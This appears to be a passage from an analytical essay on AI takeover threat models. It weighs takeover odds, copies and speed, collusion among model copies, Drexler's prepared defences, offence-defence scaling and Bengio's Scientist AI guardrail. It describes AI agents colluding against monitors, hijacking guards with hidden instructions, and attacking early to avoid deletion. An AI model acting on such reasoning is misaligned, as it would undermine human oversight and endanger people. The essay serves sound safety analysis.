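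Even an agent with a chance of winning might not try. Grace says that taking over the universe would help with her romantic life if it took no effort or resources, but it would take so much of both that the idea is laughable. She asks how much easier it would have to be for an AI system before it became the obvious thing to do. Suppose an agent values complete control at 1, being shut down after a failed attempt at 0, and carrying on with its work at 0.2. It would gain from an attempt only if its chance of success were above 20%. At 9%, it would do better to keep working or wait for better odds.

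### Copies and speed

A few models can run as a very large number of agents, which is probably the best answer to doubts that a few could take control. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Karnofsky argues that even without superintelligence, AI systems with human-like skills would endanger all of civilisation if they were trying to disempower humanity and their population was comparable to humanity's. By "defeat", he literally means that AI could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. The essay leaves for later the question of why AI systems would want to do this.

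A few AI systems could become a large population of copies because training a model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so the computers that trained it can then run a huge number of copies. *Wouldn't humans triumph over a rogue AI* cites Karnofsky's estimate of several hundred million copies of a human-level AI, or about 5–10% of the world's working-age population. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei estimates that the computing clusters expected by about 2027 could run millions of instances, each taking in information and acting at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. A million of these, running day and night, would do as many hours of human-speed work as 42 million to 420 million people working 40-hour weeks.

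With enough hardware, the number of copies could grow much further. 80,000 Hours, which interviewed Karnofsky, describes a possible future in which tens or hundreds of billions of human-level machines do most of the world's thinking. *Analysing a 2036 Takeover Scenario*, whose writer claims no specialist knowledge, calls Karnofsky's conclusion plausible but doubts that it depends on so many copies. The contest formula somewhat supports this doubt, because a small force can do well against weak opposition.

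Fast thinking helps much less when the rest of the world is slow. Amodei notes that the physical world, or other software, may limit how quickly an instance can act. If a project's time is split evenly between thinking and waiting for experiments and deliveries, thinking 100 times faster makes the project only about twice as fast.

It also matters what the copies are doing. Grace points out that most AI work may go to the tasks people assign, leaving very little for schemes to gain power. Suppose AI systems do 20% of the world's mental work, and one misaligned model does a quarter of that. If its copies can secretly divert 2% of their effort, they have

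0.2 × 0.25 × 0.02 = 0.001,

or 0.1% of the world's mental work, for their own plans. In an open rebellion they could use their full 5%, but only for as long as they kept control of the computers they ran on.

Copying therefore helps some agents much more than others. A misaligned model that companies already run in millions of copies has computers from the start, whereas a hobbyist's agent, or one that has escaped from a laboratory, has to buy, rent or steal them. Copying does little to support the version of the reply in which someone builds an agent that nobody else wants, because nobody else will supply the hardware.

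### A threshold that moves

Jenner and Treutlein think it is a mistake to ask whether a slightly superhuman system could overpower humanity. They expect people to keep setting AI harder objectives, and if that happens, some system will eventually be able to disempower humanity. The important question is then whether the world becomes safe first. They suspect that taking over the world is easier than making sure no later AI system ever does.

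Adam Gleave, an AI safety researcher, objected in the comments that this assumes the rest of the world doesn't change. He agreed that some sufficiently capable system could take over the world of 2022. But he argued that as AI improves, people will get better at aligning and controlling it, possibly with help from other AI systems, so a takeover will require a more capable system. An AI system might also serve its own interests best by working within an economy where humans own most of the property.

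Gleave compared AI systems to soldiers. For much of history, a trained soldier with a sword and shield was only slightly more capable than a civilian, and a small group of civilians could beat one. Guns, cannons and missiles have since made a single soldier far more powerful. Jenner and Treutlein's reasoning implies that one soldier should eventually be able to take over the world. Gleave granted that this is not entirely far-fetched, since the Spanish conquest of the Inca Empire began with 168 soldiers, and a far smaller modern force could probably defeat it. But no single soldier today could take over even a small city.

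The analogy is a good reply to anyone who considers only an agent's capabilities. But it is weakened by the fact that a soldier can't copy himself or design a better soldier, and depends on other people for ammunition. Gleave also noted that most soldiers want to serve their country, which partly explains why coups are fairly rare. A misaligned AI system would, by definition, lack that kind of loyalty.

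In *All of Erik Jenner's Comments + Replies*, Jenner conceded that he and Treutlein had not dealt with this objection well. He thought AI would probably improve much faster than people's ability to manage it. He agreed that help from other AI systems could be important, but said nobody yet knew exactly how to make the methods for supervising them work well enough.

He also described a way to lose control without a decisive battle. AI systems might rarely break laws noticeably, and humans might still own the whole economy on paper but find it harder and harder to get the outcomes they wanted. Gleave wasn't sure that this would be worse than the present, because large corporations and states already outwit individuals, who are still much better off than people were in the Stone Age. Jenner answered that the trend could reverse. Systems that pursue rough measures of what people want may help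 up to a point, then do serious harm as they pursue those measures more intensely.

This slow loss of control may be more likely than a coup. But it gives the reply little support, because it would involve many AI systems throughout the economy, and the reply is supposed to hold even if most systems are harmless.

### How far ahead would the leader be?

Gleave's argument requires defenders to improve about as quickly as attackers, but the Incas had no time to acquire steel swords and crossbows. Whether the argument holds for AI therefore depends on how far the most advanced AI gets ahead of everyone else's.

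How much a lead of a few months matters depends on the rate of progress. If one developer is L months ahead and the effectiveness of AI doubles every T months, the leader's system is 2^(L/T) times as effective as its nearest rival. The leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart, so the table assumes a lead of three months. The last column shows how long a system would take to go from 10 times to 99 times as effective as opponents that do not improve. In the earlier example, with m equal to 1, that increase raised the chance of success from 9% to 50%. The doubling times are invented, because nobody has measured how effective AI systems are at gaining power.

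| Effectiveness doubles every | Advantage from a three-month lead | Time from 10 to 99 times as effective |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 1.2 times | 3.3 years |
| 3 months | 2 times | 10 months |
| 2 weeks | About 90 times | 7 weeks |

With yearly doubling, the leader has nothing like a superpower, and people have years to notice that AI systems are becoming dangerous. If doubling instead takes two weeks, a three-month lead is almost enough to match the rest of the world, even if everyone resists.

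Rapid growth of this kind would probably require AI to improve itself. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that AI will improve itself in a loop until models are so capable that present-day estimates of what AI can't do no longer matter. Drexler also accepts that AI could greatly speed up AI research, and that a company whose private tools sharply accelerated its progress could move far ahead of its competitors. Very fast progress would therefore make less secure his expectation that the rest of the world will have far more AI capacity than any one system.

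Grace replies that feedback loops run at very different speeds. Technology already helps people improve technology, and this hasn't caused an explosion. Proponents therefore have to show that the loop is fast, as well as that AI is helping to build better AI.

A slower rise would give people more chances to learn from failure. Drexler observes that small successes and failures usually come before large ones. Engineers achieved low-power nuclear chain reactions before nuclear explosions, and small aircraft crashed before large ones did. If agents improved slowly, clumsy attempts to gain power would probably come before a competent one. But he adds that if the world's computers are already powerful enough for broadly superhuman AI once someone finds the right software, change could be faster than any in the history of technology.

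Jenner argued that the speed of progress limits how reassuring Gleave's argument can be. If very fast progress would prevent AI systems from staying within human institutions, someone who thinks there is a 30% chance of such progress should put the chance of this good outcome at no more than 70%. Gleave was fairly sceptical of a transition lasting less than six months, but he worried that society might fail to adapt even over several years.

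### Would the few work together?

A large population of copies is much less dangerous if its members act separately. In the contest example, agents with 1% of resources and ten times their opponents' effectiveness had about a 1% chance of success when m was 2. If they split into ten equal groups, and each faced the full opposition alone, each group would have a chance of about 0.01%, or 0.1% for all ten. (If m is 1, splitting up makes almost no difference.)

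Copies of the same model may find it easier to cooperate than human plotters, who can rarely be sure that the others will decide as they do. *Wouldn't humans triumph over a rogue AI* suggests that each copy would know that the others think as it does. Suppose two copies must each decide whether to join a plot or report it, and they can't exchange messages. If each is sure that the other will decide as it does, the only possible outcomes are that both join or both report. Each then picks whichever it prefers, so they can start the plot without communicating.

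This works only if the copies want the same outcome. If each copy wants power for itself, it can predict just as reliably that the others will betray it. Copies with different tasks and different information may also reach different conclusions, and Hägele and colleagues found that even repeated attempts at the same task become less consistent as models reason for longer. Agents shared accounts in AISI's July exercise, which is some evidence that instances can cooperate, but those agents all had the same task.

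Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, assumes that copies will act together. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he imagined a future with one to five leading companies, each running a million copies of each of its one to three smartest models. He concluded that "basically 10 minds" would decide almost everything. Ten parties could reach an agreement far more easily than ten million. If he is right, the critics' observation that most kinds of AI system are only weakly agentic would matter little, because most kinds would have almost no influence.

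Agreement between different models is harder to explain. Gleave pointed out that many coups fail because the plotters can't coordinate, and anyone ready to break promises and overthrow the existing order is an untrustworthy partner. Different goals don't automatically lead to war either. Fighting usually harms both sides, and companies and countries with conflicting interests usually bargain instead. A misaligned system might therefore get more from a deal with people than from a risky alliance with other AI systems.

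Jenner expected AI systems to become fairly likely to collude at some point, though he wasn't sure this was the most important disagreement. Gleave pointed out that if developers train AI systems to be more cooperative, the systems may work better with people but may also find it easier to trust each other in a plot.

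## Could many weaker systems hold a few strong ones in check?

In 2019, Drexler expected somebody to build dangerous general agents unless others stopped them, but he thought the world could live with such agents if people prepared. If he is right, critics can accept that a few strong agents will appear and still deny that a takeover is likely.

### Drexler's prepared world

Drexler argues that powerful AI services can arrive before general agents, and that people can use them to build very strong defences before anyone opposes the work. These defences would then hold hostile agents in check when they appear. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* describes some services detecting rogue agents that cause trouble, others planning how to get rid of them, and others designing weapons to fight them.

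The preparation has four parts:

1. AI systems play attackers and defenders in simulations. The simulations are generous about which attacks would work, and the defenders get far greater resources.
2. People put the winning defences in place before any attack, with more equipment and computing power than they seem to need.
3. Surveillance sets an upper limit on the physical harm that each untrustworthy actor could do.
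4. Security services use ample resources to block threats before they develop.

Suppose a hostile agent needs a laboratory that can make viruses. The simulations explore thousands of ways to get one, and the defenders watch for the equipment that every way requires. The agent may be much cleverer than the system that checks equipment orders, but it still can't make a virus without the equipment.

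The plan does not require anybody to have solved alignment, because the defending services have limited tasks. Drexler also wants the defences to be purely defensive. Countries now protect themselves partly with weapons that could be used to attack, so each country's preparations alarm the others. For software, he points to operating systems with mathematical proofs of security. (A proof of this kind holds only if its assumptions about the hardware and the users are true.)

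This approach would require a lot of surveillance. Drexler accepts that crude security measures might need strong interventions or strict limits on what people can own, and he hopes that better designs would be milder. He leaves open who would run the system and how powerful governments would come to agree on it.

### Would there be time to prepare?

Wei Dai didn't see why there would be a period of "unopposed preparation". Drexler argues only that services can come before agents, and Dai thought people could easily assemble agents from services. If so, the agents would arrive almost as early as the services.

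Shah suspected that Drexler had written about defence mainly to answer people, including Shah, who kept saying that agents would outperform services. Shah also thought that agents with very long-term plans might take longer to develop, because the training methods of 2019 produced systems that optimised over limited periods and it was unclear how to move beyond that. Dai asked why the breakthrough needed for long-term planning should come later than the breakthroughs that services needed. Shah shared Drexler's intuition that it was harder but didn't really know why. He agreed that this was an important crux and that Drexler's arguments were not strong enough to convince everyone.

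Drexler expected a delay because he thought conceptual breakthroughs were needed, but he came to doubt that after GPT-4. Events since then have supported Dai's view, because the models that provide services today can also run as agents, with no long gap between the two.

Dai also worried that services that increase risk might arrive before those that reduce it, because many of the first kind only have to solve narrow technical problems, while many of the second need broad reasoning. For example, a system that designs a toxin mainly needs to know chemistry, but one that advises governments on which laboratories to inspect also has to understand trade, law and politics. Ngo thought this was a good point and added that if services arrived and caused no disaster, people would probably conclude that the warnings about AI had been wrong. They would then have less reason to use the quiet period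 to prepare.

Failed attacks could give defenders a reason to act. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* argues that a misaligned system may attack early, even with poor odds, if it expects its developer to delete or replace it soon. But Shah, looking back in about 2021, doubted that defenders could count on visible failures, because a system doesn't have to learn to take over the world by trial and error. It could make a plan, learn genetics from textbooks, and act only when it was confident of success. Impatient systems would make takeover harder for patient ones by warning defenders, but only if the impatient ones came first.

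The time defenders have now depends largely on who gets the best models first. The leading American AI developers are so close in capability that one of them could give defenders a lead of only a few months by sharing its newest model with them first. That is long enough to search a lot of software for flaws, but probably too short to set up worldwide checks on laboratory equipment.

### More spending can help either side

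Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, show that a technology's offence-defence balance can change as spending grows, even if the two sides keep spending in the same proportion. People often discuss the balance as if it were fixed for each technology.

Their main example is the "zero-day", a software flaw that the developers and users don't know about. Suppose a system has N flaws, the attacker finds A of them at random, and the defender finds and repairs D of them at random. The attacker can expect to have

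A × (N − D) / N

flaws to use. If there are 100 flaws and the two sides make equal efforts, the results are:

| Flaws each side finds | Flaws the attacker can use |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 100 | 0 |

At first, extra effort helps the attacker, because the two sides mostly find different flaws. Later it helps the defender, because few flaws remain that only the attacker knows about. Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in ground invasions, where a small defending army leaves gaps that an invader can break through, but a large enough one can hold the whole border.

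The pattern appears when fully protecting any one point stops an attack there, and the defender can eventually afford to protect every point. Missile defence probably fails the second condition, because interceptors can get in each other's way. If a ship fires one interceptor at each missile and each interceptor has a 90% chance of hitting, on average one missile gets through when 10 are fired and 10 get through when 100 are fired, so damage grows as both sides spend more.

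When a few agents face many defenders, the two sides' efforts are unequal. Suppose the defenders find 90 of 100 flaws and a hostile agent finds 10. On average, the agent will find one flaw the defenders missed, and it has about a 67% chance of finding at least one, even though the defenders found nine times as many flaws. If the defenders find 99, the agent's chance falls to 10%. If an attacker needs only one opening, then having most of the world's AI systems on the defending side is not enough, because the defenders have to find nearly every flaw.

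The model assumes that software gains no new flaws, although programmers keep writing code, and that the two sides search independently. Garfinkel and Dafoe point out that automated tools may tend to find the same flaws, which would help the defender. This is encouraging if both sides use similar AI models, but an agent with a better model may find flaws that the defenders' tools always miss.

The model also assumes that a flaw is harmless once the defenders have found it, even if nobody has repaired it. Suppose the defenders find 90 of 100 flaws but have repaired only 45 when the agent starts looking. Then 55 are still open, and an agent that finds 10 of the 100 can expect to use five or six. If AI finds flaws faster than people can repair them, counting discoveries may therefore overstate how much it improves security.

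Garfinkel and Dafoe thought the short-term effect of automated flaw-finding was ambiguous. In the long run, they expected it to favour defence decisively if defenders could find most of their flaws faster than new ones appeared. The incidents of 2026 suggest that many organisations cannot yet do this. Claude models got past the defences of real systems during exercises, although one attentive person stopped Mythos 5's attack on a public software project. These are only a few cases, and none of the agents was trying to take over anything.

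### Software, disease, persuasion and money

In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Bengio is not at all sure that a majority of good AIs would defeat a rogue minority, because the minority could choose a method of attack that strongly favours the attacker. He is replying to the argument that good AIs would win because there are more good people than bad.

His main example is a biological weapon. An attacker can develop one in secret and release it all at once, and the disease then spreads while defenders look for a cure. States have rarely used such weapons, largely because the disease might spread to their own people. That risk would not deter an AI system that wanted to eliminate humanity.

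Suppose an outbreak starts with 100 cases, the number doubles every four days, and a vaccine is ready after 80 days. By then there are about 105 million cases. If early detection lets the defenders start work 20 days sooner, there are only about 3 million cases when the vaccine is ready. Garfinkel and Dafoe leave pathogens for later work, but their conditions suggest which defences would improve most with spending. A vaccine usually protects against one disease, and nobody can make one for every disease an attacker might design. Clean indoor air and protective masks work against many airborne diseases at once, so they come closer to protecting every point.

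Software is easier to defend than people in one respect, because a developer can send the fix for a flaw to millions of computers, whereas nobody can do this for people's openness to persuasion. Bengio mentions a study at EPFL, a Swiss university, in which GPT-4 was more persuasive than ordinary humans when it had seen people's Facebook pages. But persuading enough people to matter usually takes time and leaves many witnesses. One reader of Drexler's later work argued that slower defenders would be at little disadvantage here, because changing people's minds is slow for the attacker too.

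An even slower route to takeover is gradual economic gain, in which AI systems come to control more resources than people do, as Karnofsky imagines on Cold Takes. Defenders would have years to react, and familiar tools such as taxes, audits and competition law might be enough. But each step could be legal and useful to somebody, so a security service would have no grounds to stop a firm run by an AI system from buying another factory. Preventing this kind of takeover depends more on whether people want to keep control of property than on how good their defending systems are.

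Strength on one route doesn't make up for weakness on another. If the defenders have a 99% chance of holding each of three routes and a 60% chance of holding the fourth, an agent that knows this will choose the fourth and succeed 40% of the time. But success on one route may not be nearly enough for a takeover. An agent that breaks into a bank still has to keep the money, buy what it needs and survive the response. If a takeover requires three such successes, each with a 40% chance given the ones before it, the agent's overall chance is 6.4%. This is a good reason to build defences that slow an agent down after its first success, even if those defences couldn't have prevented that success.

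### Byrnes's case against ordinary defences

Byrnes doubts that well-behaved AGIs can defend against bad ones because of the offence-defence balance, people's lack of trust, limits on resources and the need to prevent bad AGIs in the first place. He thinks better cybersecurity, global coordination and a more resilient society are unlikely to solve these problems.

The lack of trust could be especially harmful when a defending system needs to act quickly. Suppose it reports that it has found a hostile agent in a data centre that serves three hospitals, and asks for permission to shut the centre down. A misaligned system trying to cause chaos might send the same report. The hospital managers would be sensible to check it, but the hostile agent could copy itself elsewhere while they did.

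The law also limits defenders. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* points out that a defending AI acts for people or companies who have to obey the law and are liable if the AI breaks it. If the hostile agent moves to a rented computer abroad, the defender can't lawfully break in after it. A government could give defenders emergency powers, but would then have to trust them even more.

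A good defence may also have to reach far beyond what it protects. *Michael Thiessen's Shortform* describes an AI that defends a home. It can't just guard the door, because another AI might cut off the power or destroy its chip with a laser. To keep the home safe, it would have to monitor and control a part of the world vastly larger than the home. This exaggerates what most threats require. A battery, for example, would deal with the power cut. The claim is closer to the truth for a disease that somebody could make in any of thousands of laboratories.

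Byrnes concludes that only extreme measures may work: forcibly preventing anyone from building AGI, setting up a massive defence system, or relying on friendly AGIs that are not "corrigible", meaning that people could not correct them or switch them off. Drexler's prepared world is close to the massive defence system, so he and Byrnes agree more than they seem to about what safety would require. They disagree about whether people could have such a system ready in time and whether task-focused services could run it.

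### A guardrail without goals

Bengio and colleagues propose a defender that wouldn't need to be an agent. Their "Scientist AI", described in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, would explain the world without trying to change it. One part would generate theories that fit the data, and another would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. As a guardrail, it would work like this:

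1. An agent proposes an action.
2. The Scientist AI estimates the probability that the action would cause harm.
3. If the probability is above a limit that people have chosen, the system blocks the action.

Suppose an agent wants to install an update on every computer in a hospital, and the limit is 1%. On one theory, which is 90% likely, the update is sound and has a 0.1% chance of causing harm. On the other, which is 10% likely, it contains a hidden fault and has a 5% chance of causing harm. The average risk is

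0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.0059,

or about 0.6%, so a simple guardrail would allow the update. A more cautious one would use the worst theory that is still plausible, put the risk at 5%, and block it. A research abstract on Mila's *Pietro Greiner* page takes a similar approach. It looks for cautious but plausible theories in order to put an upper limit on the risk under the true theory, which nobody knows.

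The limit on each action's chance of causing harm would have to be very low for an agent that takes many actions. If an agent takes 1,000 actions, each with an independent 0.5% chance of causing harm, every action falls under a 1% limit, but the chance that at least one causes harm is over 99%. A much lower limit would prevent this but would also block more useful work.

Several design measures are meant to stop the Scientist AI from developing goals of its own. It learns from fixed data, never from the effects of its answers, and keeps no lasting memory of its interactions. It can also answer as though it didn't exist, which matters because a forecast can change what it predicts, as when an election forecast influences voters. Bengio and colleagues accept that agency might still emerge, and that asking the system to write plans could bring back some of the danger.

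They also accept that no computer can consider every theory. They compare the search for good theories to looking for all the world's mountains with very poor sight and only an altimeter. The system could start with every theory that human scientists have proposed, but it might miss a better one. The guardrail would therefore be weakest against a strong agent that invents a completely new kind of attack.

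Bengio launched a non-profit, LawZero, to develop the idea. Campus Technology's *New Nonprofit to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI* (2025) describes the plan to run Scientist AI alongside autonomous agents, where it would block actions it considers too risky. According to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, the immediate goal is a tool that could be attached to existing models. In July 2026, LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* announced a mathematical framework for an AI that makes honest predictions without pursuing goals. The framework is an argument that such a system would be safe, but LawZero would still have to show that a guardrail based on it can keep up with a frontier agent.

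Even a perfect guardrail does nothing if an agent's owner doesn't install it. Bengio and colleagues think some operators may deliberately release self-preserving agents because they misjudge the risk, want the profit, or would like AI to replace humanity. The reply is about these operators. A law could require guardrails, but the least careful developers might ignore it.

However, other people could use the same predictor to protect themselves. A bank could use it to check large transfers, and a company that makes DNA could use it to check the orders it receives. The agent would then face a guardrail whether or not its owner wanted one. But the bank would see only a single transfer and would know much less than the owner about the agent's plans. These checks would work better if banks, laboratories and computing companies shared what they saw, which would bring back the surveillance in Drexler's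 plan.

### Do the defenders have to be agents?

A defence can be fast without being strongly agentic. A fire sprinkler reacts much faster than a firefighter, without any planning. A commenter suggested that AI police might be less effective as a service than as an agent. Shah thought this was likely, but he pointed out that watching for broken rules is a limited task that people were already automating. Defenders who have done most of their thinking in advance may need only simple systems when the attack comes.

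This works for attacks that somebody has foreseen. But a defence made of fixed rules would get stuck, like Grace's house-tidier in front of the wardrobe, against an agent that keeps finding new routes. Slate Star Codex asks a similar question about planning a defence against nuclear attack, where there are few past examples to learn from. Drexler answers that a system can reason about unfamiliar problems and still be a service. People could ask it for a plan, read the plan and decide whether to use it.

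How well that works depends on how fast the attack is. Spending a day reading a plan does little harm if the attacking agent is slowly buying up companies, but could be disastrous if it is spreading through computer networks in minutes. A single agent running the defense would be quicker, and one reader of Drexler's later work argued that it could also coordinate the response on every front. Another participant in that discussion thought this would lead to a race, since a country may feel it has to match a rival that automates slightly more of its forces.

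If defenders need to be strong agents, deploying them adds to the risk they are meant to reduce. The critics' peaceful world contains few strong agents because few people want them, but every government would want one for protection. Suppose 10 governments each deploy a defending agent, and each agent has an independent 2% chance of being dangerously misaligned. There is then about an 18% chance that at least one is, and it would already have computing power, legal authority and access to security systems. Byrnes's friendly AGIs would be the most dangerous defenders if they turned out not to be friendly, because nobody could switch them off.

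### Would the defenders stay loyal?

An advantage of using a weak pseudo-agent as a guard is that nobody can bribe it. A fraud detector that only scores transactions has no goals that a hostile agent could offer to advance. But an agent might deceive it or take it over. In Gray Swan's tests, attackers using hidden instructions nearly always managed to do this to one open model. A carelessly chosen guard could therefore become another system for the attacker to use.

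Strong agents are harder to fool, but they may have their own aims, which would give them a reason to collude. Drexler thinks collusion between AI systems is fragile and easy to disrupt. People can run many different systems of similar ability and have them compete, with some proposing solutions and others looking for faults in those solutions. If the critics keep no memory of earlier rounds, they can't build up an exchange of favours with the proposers.

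The systems have to be different from one another for this to work. If three monitors each have an independent 10% chance of siding with the attacker, the chance that all three do is 0.1%. If they are copies of one model, that chance could be close to 10%. The attacker might also be a copy of that model, since the most widely used models will probably run on both sides.

Defenders could avoid this by using models from several developers, but only a few developers have frontier models. To get more variety, defenders would have to include weaker models, which may be easier for a strong agent to fool.
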